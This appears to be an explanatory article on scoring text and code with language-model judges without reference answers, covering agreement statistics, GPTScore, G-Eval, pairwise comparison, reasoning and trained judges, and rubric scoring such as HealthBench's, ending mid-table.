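# Scoring Text and Code with Language Models Without Reference Answers

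## What scoring without a reference means

Reference-free scoring means grading a text or program from a description of its task and a list of criteria, without a known good answer for comparison. The grader is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes written instructions (a prompt) and returns a score, a label or a choice between two candidates. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it broadly as using language models to evaluate things against rules, criteria or preferences set in advance. Developers use the scores to compare systems, pick the best of several outputs, clean training data and reward a model during training.

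An invented news story shows the difference a reference makes. Inspectors have found rust in the supports of a town's harbour bridge, and the council has voted to close it for six months of repairs. An editor summarises the story as "The harbour bridge will close for six months of repairs." A program summarises it as "Rusty supports force the town to shut its bridge for half a year."

The program's summary scores only 0.3 on word overlap with the editor's sentence, because it contains just three of the editor's ten words ("the", "bridge" and "for"). No pair of neighbouring words matches. But the false sentence "The harbour bridge will close for six years of repairs" scores 0.9.

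Suppose we give a language model the article, the program's summary and one criterion: "Consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary. Answer from 1 to 5." The prompt doesn't include the editor's sentence. A model that reads the article correctly will find the rust, the closure and the six months there and answer 5, and it will give the "six years" sentence a low score. Most of the research on the method tests how often real models read correctly.

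The editor's sentence is a reference, meaning a text, usually human-written, that is known to be a good answer. The article is the source, which the output must respect. Because the source is an input to the task, a grader that reads it is still working without a reference. The language model is the judge, the program's summary is the response, and the 5 is the judge's verdict. A prompt normally also contains a task description ("summarise this article in one sentence for newspaper readers"). Consistency is one criterion, and a rubric is a written set of criteria, often with a description of each level or a number of points for each item.

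*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls the response a "hypothesis" and includes the source in the "context", which covers everything a metric uses apart from the response and the reference. In translation the context is the original text, and in dialogue it is the conversation so far. The judge can grade one response by itself (pointwise scoring) or choose the better of two (pairwise comparison). Gu and colleagues reprint a prompt template for each, and neither template has a slot for a reference. The pointwise template has slots for an article, a summary and the names of four qualities to rate from 1 to 5, and the pairwise one has slots for an article and two summaries.

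### Why researchers wanted references, and where they fall short

Human rating is slow and expensive. People pay for a reference once and can then use it to grade any number of systems, and everyone who runs the calculation gets the same result. The classic method is to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, a metric for translation, computes the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short responses. ROUGE, which *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for summaries, in its basic form computes the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the response. The 0.3 above is a ROUGE score for single words.

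Such counts are easy to compute but crude. Lin (2004), who designed ROUGE, showed that "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same n-gram score against the reference "police killed the gunman". Later metrics are meant to compare meaning. BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents words in context, and BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings. But the older counts are still common. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarisation papers from recent language-technology conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. In 66% of the cases where papers used a language model as judge, they did so without references.

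A single reference is rarely enough, because people say the same thing in many ways and disagree about what belongs in a summary. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, Lin and Hovy found agreement between human assessors so low on a 2001 summarisation dataset that they called for more references, but each extra one costs money. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a chatbot's reply or a short story, there are so many acceptable outputs that a handful of references covers very few of them. Ito and colleagues count these tasks among the main reasons for scoring without references.

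The choice of reference can also change which system ranks first. *References Matter* tested this on SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries with eleven human-written references for each of 100 articles. It ranked 20 summarisation systems by their scores against one randomly drawn reference per article, repeated this for 100 draws, and measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. BLEU reached only 0.38 and ROUGE on single words 0.51, and some pairs of draws gave negatively correlated rankings. BERTScore reached 0.79 and BLEURT 0.86. The result is therefore strong evidence against using n-gram metrics with one reference, but much weaker evidence against using references at all. Rankings became more stable with more references, though one version of ROUGE needed five to ten to match BERTScore with one. The effect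 also depends on the task. Every metric gave fairly stable rankings on a dataset of headline-length summaries, which leave little room for variation.

When the researchers scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text, the average on the longest-match version of ROUGE was below 30 out of 100 on all three datasets. Using ROUGE this way treats human summaries as the gold standard, yet they scored poorly against each other. It is also now doubtful that they are the gold standard. Three students of computational linguistics rated human and machine summaries without knowing which was which, and they often scored the machine summaries higher. For coherence, they gave Claude 3.5 an average of 4.75 out of 5 and the human writers 4.54. Distance from a reference is a poor measure of quality once responses are as good as the references.

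Grading without references is older than prompting. Some metrics learn from past human ratings. COMET-QE, for example, predicts a human score for a translation from the source and the translation. Others use likelihood, the probability that a second model assigns to the response given the source. Prism-src does this with a multilingual translation model, and the dialogue metrics USR and FED also build on pretrained language models. Question-answering metrics, common for summaries, generate questions, answer them once from the article and once from the summary, and check whether the answers match. Ito and colleagues point out that many of these methods need training data that people have to produce, and that comparison with a source can expose an invented fact but does little to detect rambling or rudeness. Prompted scorers, such as the early examples G-Eval and GPTScore, need only a new sentence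 in the prompt to grade a new quality.

### Testing the judge

A judge's score may not measure what the prompt asked for, so researchers check it with a meta-evaluation. They run the judge on responses that already have human ratings or a known outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests, and compare the judge's scores with these labels. Even if the judge never sees a reference answer, people may have used one to produce the labels.

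The comparison can work response by response or system by system. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) explains that system-level comparisons average each system's scores and then compare the averages. Averaging reduces noise, so system-level figures usually look better, but a judge that ranks ten systems well may still score individual responses unreliably.

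Several statistics describe the match. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. For human scores x and judge scores y,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no linear relation. The formula subtracts each rater's own average, so adding three points to every judge score doesn't change the result. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the judge puts the responses in the human order, however uneven the gaps between scores. Kendall's tau takes the number of response pairs that both raters put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that rank statistics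 penalize a metric as much for swapping two nearly tied systems as for a serious mistake. For that reason, the annual competition for translation metrics switched to Pearson's correlation for whole systems in 2014.

Cohen's kappa is for labels, such as pass and fail. It corrects the observed rate of agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, for the rate p<sub>e</sub> that two raters would reach by chance if each kept handing out labels in their usual proportions:

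$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, and on a numerical scale it gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. For both statistics, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The table shows made-up scores out of 10 for five responses, with a pass mark of 5.

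| | Human | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Response B | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Response C | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Response D | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Response E | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Average error | | +3 | 0 |
| Pearson | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Kappa (pass or fail) | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Alpha (numerical scale) | | 0.05 | 0.82 |

Judge X ranks the responses in the same order as the human but scores each one three points too high. It therefore passes all five where the human passes two, and a judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero. Judge Y swaps neighbouring responses in the ranking, but its scores are at the right level overall. Judge X is the better choice for finding the best of the five, since it picks E as the human does, and Judge Y is better for deciding which responses are good enough.

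Real judges show the same split. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays using an official rubric. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Amazon's Nova Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. All 12 models' correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Adjusting each judge on 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of that offset but did not correct how the judges ranked the essays.

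Small models often score too generously. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that on a 100-point scale Llama 3 8B scored weak responses 23 points above the human average and Qwen2.5 7B almost 10 points above it. Both models also ranked responses poorly, with Pearson correlations of 0.28 and 0.34. Generous scoring can itself make a ranking worse, because scores bunch together near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the better response of a pair often got more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less, with many ties. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs.

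A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge can apply a threshold well. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) tested 54 judges, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also matched the human raters on kappa. (These judges saw the correct answers, so the result is relevant to the choice of statistic but not to reference-free scoring.) For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports kappa on the pass/fail decision as well as the correlations. Comparing statistics can also help identify the kind of disagreement. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 agreed poorly on some metrics, and alpha was about as low as Spearman's correlation. If they had differed only in strictness,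 Spearman's would have stayed high.

Plain percentages of agreement need the most care. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human choices between pairs of chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the humans 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar gaps. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that probably explains only part of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. Their percentage also leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where each pair has one correct choice and no ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90.

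All these numbers also depend on the human raters. Tiwari's nine raters correlated at 0.97 with one another, so noise in the human ratings cannot explain the judges' low scores. When people disagree more, researchers often pool their ratings into one label, which hides the disagreement and makes the target more consistent than any single person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore also treats the judge as one more rater and compares it with each human separately. Even a consistent panel may be the wrong one for the purpose. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores on the same SummEval summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

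## How a prompted model turns instructions into a score

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and it writes by choosing one token after another. The designer of a judge can therefore derive a score from the text the model writes, the probabilities it computes, or both. The main methods of 2023 differed in which they used, and later judges still build on them.

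### Scoring a response by its probability

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, used only the probabilities. Their prompt never asks for a grade. It tells the model to do the task well, and the score measures how likely the model would have been to write the response itself. To grade the fluency of a summary, for example, the prompt begins "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". The article, the cue "Tl;dr" and the summary follow. The score is

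$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d,a,S),\, \theta)$$

Here h is the response, m is the number of tokens in it, and h<sub>&lt;t</sub> are the tokens before position t. The template T combines the task description d, the definition a of the quality and the source S into a prompt, and θ are the model's parameters. Fu and colleagues gave every token the same weight w<sub>t</sub>. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

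The GPTScore paper tested 19 models, from 80 million parameters up to the 175 billion of GPT-3. On SummEval, adding the instructions raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.380 to 0.402 for coherence, and by about 0.01 for consistency, fluency and relevance. Since most of the correlation was there before the prompt named any quality, the score is mainly a general measure of how predictable the text is, and naming a quality shifts it only a little.

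Predictable text is often, but not always, good text. In the harbour bridge example, suppose the model gives "close" a probability of 0.4 and "shut" 0.1 at the same point in a summary. Choosing "shut" lowers the sum by log 4, or 1.39, although the meaning is the same. If the model gives "months" 0.6 and "years" 0.15 after the word "six", choosing "years" lowers the sum by the same amount, although "years" is false. The score therefore cannot distinguish an unusual word from a wrong fact. It also penalizes long responses if every weight is 1, because each extra token lowers the total. Setting every weight to 1/m removes this penalty by making the score an average.

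Common phrases also score well. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) strung together frequent four-word sequences at random and scored the resulting nonsense with two likelihood metrics, one based on GPT-2. Both gave the nonsense higher scores than real text. This happened in open-ended generation but not in translation or summarisation, probably because a source text makes the right words much more likely. The model's training also affects its scores. On a set of rated dialogues, Fu and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.543 from text-davinci-001 and only 0.135 from text-davinci-003, a model of the same size that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback.

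Judges that write out a score have a milder form of the same problem. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B rated sentences with likely wording higher than human raters did, and sentences with unlikely wording lower.

### Asking for a score and averaging the answers

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) asks the model for a grade directly. Its coherence prompt for news summaries starts with a task introduction ("Your task is to rate the summary on one metric"). The criterion follows, with a scale from 1 to 5. This criterion defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and adds that a summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information".

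The next line of the prompt is "Evaluation Steps:", after which the model wrote three steps. The first was "Read the news article carefully and identify the main topic and key points". The second was to compare the summary with the article and check that the summary covers these points in a clear and logical order. The third was to assign a score from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues call this automatic chain-of-thought, after the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. But the model writes these steps from only the introduction and the criterion, before it sees any article, and uses the same steps for every summary, so they are more like extra instructions than reasoning about a particular case. The steps can also change the criterion. The definition of coherence is about structure, but the second step adds coverage of the key points, which is closer to relevance,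 a quality that SummEval rates separately.

The finished prompt contains the introduction, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary. It ends with a form, headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", in which the model fills in a number after the word "Coherence". Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with these numbers. One digit, such as 3, often dominates, and models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Many summaries therefore tie. Their solution was to weight each possible score s<sub>i</sub> by the probability that the model gives it:

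$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for two summaries.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 3 | 2.63 |
| Summary B | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.23 |

For summary A, the sum is 0.10 + 0.70 + 1.20 + 0.48 + 0.15 = 2.63. A judge that writes its most likely score gives both summaries a 3, but the weighted score separates them because the second most likely score is 2 for A and 4 for B. The weighted score doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are. A model that puts all its probability on 3 and a model that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce 3.00.

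GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They ran each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and counted how often each score appeared. For summary A, 20 runs would be expected to give two 1s, seven 2s, eight 3s, two or three 4s and perhaps one 5. The estimated score has a standard error of about 0.2 for both summaries. Twenty samples of each would put A and B in the right order about 98% of the time, but if their true scores were only 0.1 apart, the order would be wrong in roughly a third of cases.

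Temperature also affects how well the scores match human ratings. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, ran G-Eval's method with ChatGPT. Its Pearson correlation with human coherence ratings was 0.450 at a temperature of 1 and 0.356 at 0.3. They drew 20 samples at the higher temperature and 5 at the lower, but report that the number of samples made little difference. At a low temperature the most likely score comes up more often, so the average moves closer to that single digit.

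*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested averaging more widely, with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B as judges. The average score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons on RewardBench and MT-Bench. Ties explain much of the gain. On a nine-point scale without explanations, the most likely scores tied in 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those tied pairs, the average picked the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. A 99-point scale did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs.

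### What each part of G-Eval contributes

Liu and colleagues removed parts of G-Eval and compared GPT-4's scores with the human ratings in SummEval. The averages they report differ from the means of their figures for the four qualities, so the table gives both.

| Version | Average Spearman as printed | Mean of the four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Without probabilities | 0.502 | 0.519 |
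| Without steps | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Without description | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The description matters most on either calculation. The last version drops the task introduction, the criteria and the steps, and only asks GPT-4 to score each quality from 1 to 5. Removing just the steps or just the probabilities lowers GPT-4's average by less than 0.02. The probabilities make a larger difference for GPT-3.5, whose average falls from 0.401 to 0.346 without them.

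Kendall's tau seems to contradict this. GPT-4's tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446 when Liu and colleagues removed the probabilities, which they attribute to ties. Suppose a judge with decimal scores puts seven of ten pairs in the human order and three in the opposite order. Its tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. If rounding its scores to whole numbers ties four pairs, two that it had right and two that it had wrong, five right and one wrong remain. The difference is still 4, so dividing by all ten pairs gives 0.40 again. But tau-b, the common version of the statistic, also shrinks the denominator when there are ties, here to √(10 × 6) = 7.75. Tau-b rises to 0.52 because the rounded judge no longer ranks the hard pairs.

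The small differences in the table are also open to doubt because Chiang and Lee could not reproduce G-Eval's published figures, even with the code and GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released. They also found that the released fluency scores came from a version without the steps, and that the released fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, while SummEval's human raters had used 1 to 5.

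Chiang and Lee therefore tested the generated steps again, using ChatGPT. On SummEval, the steps raised the Pearson correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450, with smaller gains for consistency and relevance, but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat, a set of rated dialogue replies, they made no significant difference for three of four qualities and lowered the correlation for the fourth, which was whether a reply uses the facts supplied. Chiang and Lee suggest that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion. On this evidence, a prompt must have a clear criterion, while generated steps are optional and need testing on each task.

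### Several qualities in one prompt

G-Eval needs a separate prompt for each quality and, with GPT-4, runs each prompt 20 times, so rating one response on four qualities takes 80 answers. *LLM-EVAL* (Lin and Chen, 2023) reduces this to a single call for dialogue replies. Its prompt contains the conversation so far, the reply and a schema, which describes the output format and lists each quality with its range. The model returns all the scores in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. In the paper's example, a reply about feeding cream to a cat gets 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance.

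The schema barely defines each quality. A typical entry gives only the name and the range, such as "content score in the range of 0 to 100". Lin and Chen found almost no difference between this range and one from 0 to 5 with one decimal place when Claude 1.3 was the judge. The scores' Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over 11 sets of ratings, was 0.376 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.378 on the 0 to 5 scale.

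Rating several qualities in a single prompt takes fewer model calls than rating each one separately, but the scores are not independent. The model writes them in order, and each score becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found this anchoring effect on SummEval when judges rated several qualities at once. A single prompt may be acceptable for a quick overall comparison of systems, but separate prompts are safer for finding out whether a system is, for example, fluent but unreliable.

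### Scores, yes-or-no probabilities and pairwise choices

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, compared three ways to have a model judge summaries, dialogues, short stories and paraphrases. In the first, ChatGPT wrote a score, from 0 to 100 in the story prompt. In the second, an older model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a storyline is well written and consistent with its beginning, and the probability of "yes" became the score. GPTScore instead uses the probability of the response itself. In the third, ChatGPT compared two responses and chose the better one or called them equal.

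To compare the formats, Chen and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of stories and sorted them by the gap between their human ratings, from easy (very different ratings) to hard (similar ratings). The table shows Kendall's tau-b with the human ratings.

| Format | Judge | Hard pairs | Medium pairs | Easy pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score | ChatGPT | 0.168 | 0.626 | 0.825 | 0.362 |
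| Probability of "yes" | text-davinci-003 | 0.279 | 0.368 | 0.667 | 0.332 |
| Pairwise choice | ChatGPT | 0.099 | 0.298 | 0.556 | 0.197 |

Written scores did best overall. The yes-or-no probability was better on hard pairs, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability has many decimals, while ChatGPT's written scores were whole numbers. ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so the first two rows come from different models and do not show which format is better for the same model.

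The comparison between written scores and pairwise choices is cleaner, because ChatGPT produced both. The poor result for choices is surprising, since comparing two texts seems easier than placing one on a scale. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts, but none helped. When they asked which story was worse, ChatGPT's answers did not always match its earlier choices. When they asked for reasons first, it often concluded that the two stories were equally poor. They suspect that most of the stories were too weak for ChatGPT to tell apart. But its written scores did separate the same stories, so their weakness cannot be the whole explanation.

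Later results suggest that pairwise comparison needs a strong judge. Wang and colleagues asked about every pair twice, once in each order, so that a preference for the first or second position would cancel out. On RewardBench, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs when it chose between the two responses and on 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, with at best 74.2% for choices and 79.3% for separate scores. (A tie counts as half right, and all four figures use averaged probabilities.)

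The choice also depends on how many prompts are needed and what the results are for. Grading 20 responses takes 20 pointwise prompts, but comparing every pair takes 190, or 380 if each pair appears in both orders. Pairwise comparisons also don't show whether the winning response is good.

### Explaining before or after the score

G-Eval's form accepts only a number. Chiang and Lee tested whether this restriction makes the scores worse, again with ChatGPT and without the generated steps. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings in SummEval.

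| What the prompt asks for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Answer in any form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking for an explanation, either before or after the score, beat asking for a bare score on all four qualities, and neither order was clearly better. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score cannot influence it. Free-form answers also did well on three qualities, even though most consisted of just a number. At least part of the gain must therefore come from the wording of the request. Chiang and Lee guess that a model picks scores that are easier to defend when the prompt asks it for an explanation.

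Other experiments found no benefit or a loss. When Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for reasons before a story score, the Spearman correlation was 0.472, against 0.499 for the default prompt. But ChatGPT always chose the most probable token with the default prompt, while for the version with reasons it sampled tokens at random and five scores were averaged. With sampling, the default prompt reached 0.476, so asking for reasons probably lowered the correlation only slightly.

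Wang and colleagues found a clearer loss from explaining first. When the score was an average weighted by the model's probabilities, judges that didn't explain first did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. An explanation narrows the distribution over scores. Once the model has written that a response is vague, for instance, it puts nearly all the probability on one low score, so averaging adds little. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, explaining first reduced the standard deviation from 0.103 of the scale to 0.039.

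This may also reconcile the result with Chiang and Lee's. They sampled 20 answers, each with its own explanation, and averaged the scores, so different lines of argument could raise or lower the result. Wang and colleagues had the judge write one explanation, and they then read the probabilities that followed it. The task also mattered, since small judges that chose between two responses usually needed the explanation. Without it, Prometheus 2 7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

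### Reasoning judges, trained judges and judges that write nothing

Since 2025 many judges have been reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The open Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so researchers can measure its effect without changing the model or the prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this on RewardBench. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 10.5 percentage points and used 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven graded examples in the prompt instead raised the score by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation.

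The gain from reasoning varied widely between tasks. On the reasoning questions, which include mathematics and code, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. Without reasoning, the judge reached only 85.7% on these questions even when given a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On ordinary chat, where there was little room for improvement, accuracy rose only from 95.1% to 96.1%. On safety questions, a written rubric helped more than reasoning did (95.3% against 87.7%). Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat questions and on safety, which is worse than guessing.

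Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the judge worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. They trained a router to decide, for each pair, whether reasoning is worth the extra tokens. The router maximises expected accuracy within a token limit, assuming the worst mix of questions within a set distance of its training data.

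The stability of the verdicts also depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained first with the same judges answering directly. Without the explanation, most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed equally consistent or improved slightly. Written reasoning thus seems most useful when the judge must work out something, such as a calculation or a program's behaviour, that it cannot work out in a single step.

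Another approach is to train a model specifically for grading, as with Prometheus 2, which still writes its verdict as text. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reached 75.2% on RewardBench with averaged pointwise scores and no explanations, while Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, reached 72.1%.

Other trained judges write nothing at all. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, built a judge that treats grading as matching. It converts the input, which consists of the conversation, the response and the criterion, into a vector (a list of numbers). It converts the description of each rubric level into another vector and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. For input x and level description ℓ<sub>k</sub>, the score and the probability of level k are

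$$s_k = \tau \cos\left(f(x), g(\ell_k)\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The functions f and g produce the vectors, K is the number of levels, and τ is fixed at 100, so small differences in cosine change the probabilities a lot. If a rubric has two levels and their cosines are 0.80 and 0.79, the scores differ by 1, and the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The judge can then average the levels by probability, as G-Eval does.

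Paramasivam and Rajkumar built RubriX by training Qwen3-8B, a general model, on 34,261 graded examples with 2,284 different criteria. The training penalises a verdict more the further it is from the correct level. It helped most on rubrics like those in the training data. On new rubrics from the same sources, RubriX chose the exact level in 75.4% of cases, compared with 49.8% for Qwen3-8B when prompted as a judge without reasoning. The figure was 57.1% for Jev, a commercial model that reads all the options and returns a probability for each without writing text. But on eight human-labelled datasets, most of them with unfamiliar kinds of rubric, Jev was the most accurate judge on six and RubriX on none.

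The main advantage of RubriX is speed, because it computes the vector for each level once and reuses it for every response. A verdict took about 28 milliseconds whether each level description was 10 tokens long or 3,000. Over the same range, the prompted Qwen3-8B judge slowed from 32 to 516 milliseconds and Jev from 44 to 211, because both reread the whole rubric every time. The disadvantage is that RubriX never reads a response and a level description together. If the top level requires a summary to mention the rusty supports, RubriX compresses the summary into 512 numbers without taking that requirement into account, and the detail about rust may be lost.

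## How rubrics are written, applied and added up

G-Eval has the judge give one score from 1 to 5 for a broad quality such as coherence. If a summary gets a 3, the score doesn't show what is wrong with it, and two judges can agree on the 3 for different reasons. Many designers now divide the quality into small questions that a judge can answer separately. For the harbour bridge story, the questions might be whether the summary gives the length of the closure, whether it gives the reason, and whether it adds anything the article doesn't support.

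*The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls a rubric holistic if the judge gives one overall score and analytic if the judge scores each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, prefer analytic rubrics. If each criterion has its own prompt, as in G-Eval, researchers can compute kappa for each criterion to find the unreliable ones, and developers can see which requirements their system failed.

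### Types of criteria

A general rubric applies the same criteria to every response on a task, as SummEval does with coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It takes little work to write, but it can't include details specific to one prompt, such as the rusty supports. Including such details requires someone to write a new rubric for every prompt.

Criteria also differ in the verdicts they allow. A binary criterion allows two, such as met and not met. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, like a 1 to 5 scale, and a categorical criterion has unordered labels. Rao and Callison-Burch tried all three on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that a language model wrote and labelled. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the verdict on factual accuracy, the only binary criterion, matched the label in 87.0% of cases. On the four ordinal criteria, such as helpfulness, the verdict matched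 exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases but was within one level in 85% to 93%.

These percentages don't show that binary criteria are more reliable, because a judge is more likely to be right by chance when it has fewer options. An overall percentage can also hide poor results in particular categories. On response length, the categorical criterion, the judge was right in 81.0% of cases, but it recognised 70% of the overly short replies and only 14% of the overly long ones.

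### Adding up the points

The simplest total is the share of criteria the response meets. A weighted total gives important criteria more points. Some designers instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score, which *The Rules of the Game* calls implicit aggregation. This requires fewer calls to the judge but hides how much each criterion contributed.

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark for medical chatbots, uses weighted criteria. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Most criteria are each specific to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the benchmark to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above search results, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 85%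 were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content to avoid. The median answer had 12 criteria.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, but never zero. The judge reads the conversation, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the undesirable behaviour is present. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the official scoring rule. For one conversation, it amounts to

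$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j p_j v_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j,\,0)}$$

Here p<sub>j</sub> is the number of points for criterion j, and v<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Penalties lower the numerator, but only positive points count in the denominator. A perfect response therefore scores 1, and a bad one can score below 0. The benchmark result is the average score over all conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and converted to a percentage.

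Suppose a program summarises the bridge story as "The harbour bridge will close for six months, and the mayor has apologised." The article doesn't mention an apology.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the length of the closure | +5 | Met | +5 |
| Gives the reason for the closure | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Adds a claim that the article doesn't support | −4 | Met | −4 |

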